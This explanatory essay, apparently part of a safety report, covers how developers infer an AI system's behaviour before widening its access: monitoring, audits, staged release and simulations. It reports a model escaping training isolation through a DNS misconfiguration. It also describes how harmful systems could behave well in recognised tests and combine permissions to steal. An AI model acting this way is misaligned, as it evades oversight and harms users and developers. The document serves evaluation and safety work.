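Near misses are another source of evidence. When a system requests a blocked website or tries to open a forbidden file, the failed attempt can leave a trace. But developers who accurately describe a system's limits to it will see fewer near misses, because the system has no reason to attempt what it has been told is impossible. Near misses also go unnoticed if nobody monitors the system. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. The company has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which increases the computation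 they require by about 20 percent.

A model may also write about options it doesn't have, for example by noting in its reasoning that it would edit the records if it could. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. But a model that lacks an opportunity may never have thought about it, in which case its reasoning contains nothing about it for monitors to find.

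### Deducing choices in a changed environment

The calculation above depends on guesses about q. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked what an observer could deduce about an agent's choices in a new environment without such guesses. They start from five assumptions:

1. The agent behaves as though it has a causal model of the world, in which each variable depends on other variables and on influences nobody observes.
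2. It chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model.
3. The observer knows what the agent's utility is. It can range from 0 to 1.
4. The agent's model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues call this "grounding".
5. The observer has data on the results of every decision in that environment, but can't see the agent's model.

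*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives some support to the first assumption. It argues that a sufficiently general agent's behavior contains enough information to construct an approximate model of its environment, even if the agent sees only part of that environment and chooses partly at random.

The observer wants to know the agent's "preference gap" between two decisions, which is the difference in their expected utility under the agent's model of the changed environment. Many models may fit the same data, so the observer can rule out decision B only if the gap between some other decision, A, and B favors A in every one of them.

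Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. In the original environment, 40 percent of patients have blood pressure at level 1. All of these patients recover with A, and half recover with B. The developers now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that puts their blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

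The data show what happens at level 1 for the 40 percent of patients who were already there. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond at that level, so the AI could believe anything about them:

- In the worst case for A, none of the 60 percent would recover with A and all of them would with B. A's recovery rate would be 40 percent and B's would be 20 + 60 = 80 percent, a gap of −0.4.
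- In the worst case for B, the reverse holds. B's rate would be 20 percent and A's would be 40 + 60 = 100 percent, so B's gap over A would be −0.8.

In general, the smallest possible gap in favor of A is:

(share at level 1 who recover with A) + (share at level 1 who do not recover with B) − 1

Here that is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Since neither treatment's smallest gap is above zero, the observer can't rule out either one. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that fit all the data. In the first, A would cure 80 percent of the new patients and B 20 percent. In the second, A would cure 40 percent and B 80 percent. An AI with the first model would choose A and an AI with the second would choose B, even though their records are identical.

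The bounds become useful when the original environment resembled the new one. Suppose 90 percent of patients had been at level 1, and all of those patients recovered with A but only a third recovered with B. The smallest gap in favor of A would be 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, and the observer could be sure the AI would not choose B.

A permission that a system has never had is like a blood pressure that no patient has ever reached. As the share of patients at that level approaches zero, the smallest gap approaches −1, its lowest possible value, so the record rules nothing out.

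Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time:

| Situation | Smallest gap for A over B | Smallest gap for B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's predictions may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI has its own idea of recovery, which includes at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
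| Nobody knows how the AI's goal relates to recovery | −1 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The case in which nobody knows the AI's goal matters most for lack of opportunity. The original result assumes that the observer knows what the agent wants, but a developer worried about a latent objective doesn't know that. Bellot and colleagues conclude that observers can't infer anything about the agent's choices in a new environment without some assumption linking its real goal to the measured one.

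This limit applies to deductions from behavior alone. Developers also know how they trained a system, and they may have seen how similar systems behave with wider access. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds can be narrowed by either some knowledge of which variables affect which others or data from several environments.

### Auditing each expansion of access

Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit for every expansion of a system's affordances. They want each audit to include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations, and they also want enforceable plans for what happens if an evaluation finds danger.

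An audit of the options that wider access adds shows only that someone has compared them with the options the old record covers and looked for known dangers among them. It is better at finding what a system can do than what it tends to do. One demonstration is enough to prove that a system has a dangerous capability, but showing that the system has no tendency to use it requires at least a representative sample of situations, and the number of possible situations is very large.

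Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) acknowledges that current methods can at best prove the presence of dangerous capabilities, not their absence, and that audits can create false confidence. It also warns that if developers release only the systems that pass, any harmful systems among them may be unusually good at deceiving auditors.

Audits of proposed changes also miss access that nobody proposed. In September 2026, OpenAI was training a research model that was supposed to have no internet access. The model got a limited connection by using a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the service that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Apollo Research assigns such cases to separate security audits, which check whether a system could get more access than its developers intended.

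Another weakness is that permissions can be harmless separately but harmful together. An assistant that can change suppliers' bank details can't steal if somebody else approves the payments, and one that can only approve payments can't redirect them. An assistant with both permissions can pay itself. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, so an auditor who reviews each permission separately will miss nearly all of them.

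### Expanding access gradually

Sharkey and colleagues also recommend releasing a system in stages, for example to trusted researchers before the public, with an audit before each stage. Bellot and colleagues' results support this, because each stage adds an environment and they found that data from more environments narrows the bounds. Good behavior with a budget of $100 is some evidence about what a system would do with $200, provided that it would have had a reason to misuse the $100.

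A run of successful stages may not make the next one safer. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of having a harmful objective, and its access is widened in five stages. Suppose also that a harmful system misbehaves as soon as misbehavior becomes worthwhile, and that this is equally likely to happen first at any of the five stages, so each has a 2 percent chance. After four stages without misbehavior, the probability that the system is harmful has fallen from 10 percent to 2 out of 92, or about 2.2 percent. But all of that probability is now on the fifth stage, so the chance of misbehavior there has risen slightly, from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, and the system can do more damage there than at any earlier stage.

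How testers stage access matters when permissions can be combined. Suppose honest work is worth 10 to a system, changing bank details is worth 6, approving payments is worth 7, and doing both is worth 18. If testers grant one permission, withdraw it and then grant the other, they see good behavior both times. If they grant the second without withdrawing the first, the system misbehaves, but by then it has real access to both.

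Widening access in stages is most useful when developers can quickly undo each step. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. But once developers publish a model's parameters, they can't undo that step.

### Simulating access before granting it

Testers can give a system wide permissions in a simulated office, bank or computer network, where misuse harms nobody. If the system believes the setting is real, its behavior is evidence of what it would do with real access. Simulation is the easiest way to test many permissions together, but it includes only the options testers thought to build.

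Simulating wider access is better at detecting lack of opportunity than at detecting deception. A system that has behaved well only because it had few options has no plan to conceal anything, so it may take a harmful option when one appears. But it has a reason to hold back if it recognizes the simulation and understands that its behavior there will determine what access it gets. A reward-seeker might also behave well in the simulation because it expects a grader to penalize misuse.

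*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that inferences from tests become unreliable whenever a model can tell that it is in one. Two models could then behave identically in every test and differently in deployment. How much this weakens a clean result depends on how recognition varies from run to run:

- Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a harmful system would recognize every simulation and always behave well in it. Unlimited clean runs would lower the probability of a harmful objective from 10 percent only to about 6.3 percent.
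- Suppose instead that a harmful system would recognize the simulation in 60 percent of runs, independently, and would misuse its access in half of the others. Each run would then have a 20 percent chance of exposing it, and 20 clean runs would lower the probability to about 0.1 percent.

Building many different simulations is more useful than repeating one, because a single flaw could let the model recognize every run of the same design as a simulation.

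Bad behavior in a test can also mislead, because a model may do something in a setting it thinks is fictional that it would not do in a real one. Redwood Research proposes honest tests, which avoid this problem by not disguising the situation, but developers can use them only to test access they are willing to give. The UK AISI's agents had real internet access, which made their behavior more informative but also exposed people outside the test to that behavior.

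Telling a model to misbehave in a simulation doesn't show whether it would misbehave without being told to. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape its isolated training environments and reach the internet. If they fail, that is evidence only that the environment is secure against their present skills.

### Do developers re-evaluate when access changes?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as biological and chemical ones. A finding about capability also triggered one of the company's pauses in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work after assessing the cyber capabilities its Astra model might have.

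OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, requires evaluations before deployment and says that risk assessment may take place at any point in a model's life. OpenAI must also document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. A new kind of access could be one of these conditions, but the framework's rules on risk assessment and mitigation don't name any change of access that automatically requires a new evaluation. The framework treats a single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better supporting software may later bring out more capabilities.

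In November 2026, OpenAI described a process that depends more directly on access and has three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to people outside the company. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Once employees use the model, it can reach the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

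These reviews come close to what Sharkey and colleagues recommended in 2023. The main difference is that a model's access can also change within a stage. A released model that gains a connection to its users' bank accounts is still in the release stage, so a rule that applied only to moves between stages would not require a new review. The customer who makes the connection may also be unable to tell which permissions OpenAI's tests covered.

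### The case for granting access earlier

An uninformative record is not evidence that a system is dangerous, because it leaves the initial estimate of the risk unchanged. The calculation started at 10 percent, but a developer with good reason to think that training instills general values might start at 1 percent. For example, a system that learned not to deceive people in thousands of different conversations may well have learned a general constraint that also covers emails and payments.

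Good behavior in varied settings under narrow access can support the view that a system has a general constraint against deception rather than only a collection of habits. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and that a system with the constraint would always be honest in an unfamiliar setting, while one with only habits would be honest 80 percent of the time. After honest behavior in 15 unfamiliar settings, the probability of a general constraint rises to about 97 percent. However, the settings have to give the system some reason to be dishonest. Otherwise, a system with only habits may also be honest in all 15.

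The other argument for earlier access is that withholding it prevents people from gathering evidence about how the AI would behave with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature only while the equipment around it works as usual. If somebody swapped the heating and cooling wires, the thermostat would make a cold room colder, and no record of its normal operation would reveal this. An agent that kept succeeding after many such changes would need a model of how its environment works.

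The same work presents Richens and Everitt's theorem that an observer who knows such an agent's utility can learn its model from its choices. If the agent chooses perfectly in every altered environment, its choices reveal exactly how all the variables that influence its utility are related. The observer can learn this only by seeing what the agent does when conditions change.

A developer who never widens access avoids the immediate risk but learns little about what the system would do with more access. If the developer keeps training the system, it may become much more skilled before anyone sees how it uses those skills. Commercial pressure may then lead the developer to widen access in one large step instead of several small ones. Apollo Research argues that good evaluations can give developers many attempts at alignment instead of requiring them to solve it on the first try, though this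 requires early failures to be small enough to survive.

Suppose a company plans to let an AI manage $1 million, and there is a 10 percent chance that the AI would steal the money. Granting the whole budget immediately has an expected loss of $100,000. The company could instead grant $100 first, and grant the full budget only if the AI doesn't steal the $100. If there is a 50 percent chance that a dishonest AI would take the $100, the test loses $5 on average and lowers the total expected loss to about $50,000. Almost all of that loss comes from the chance that the AI would steal $1 million but not $100.
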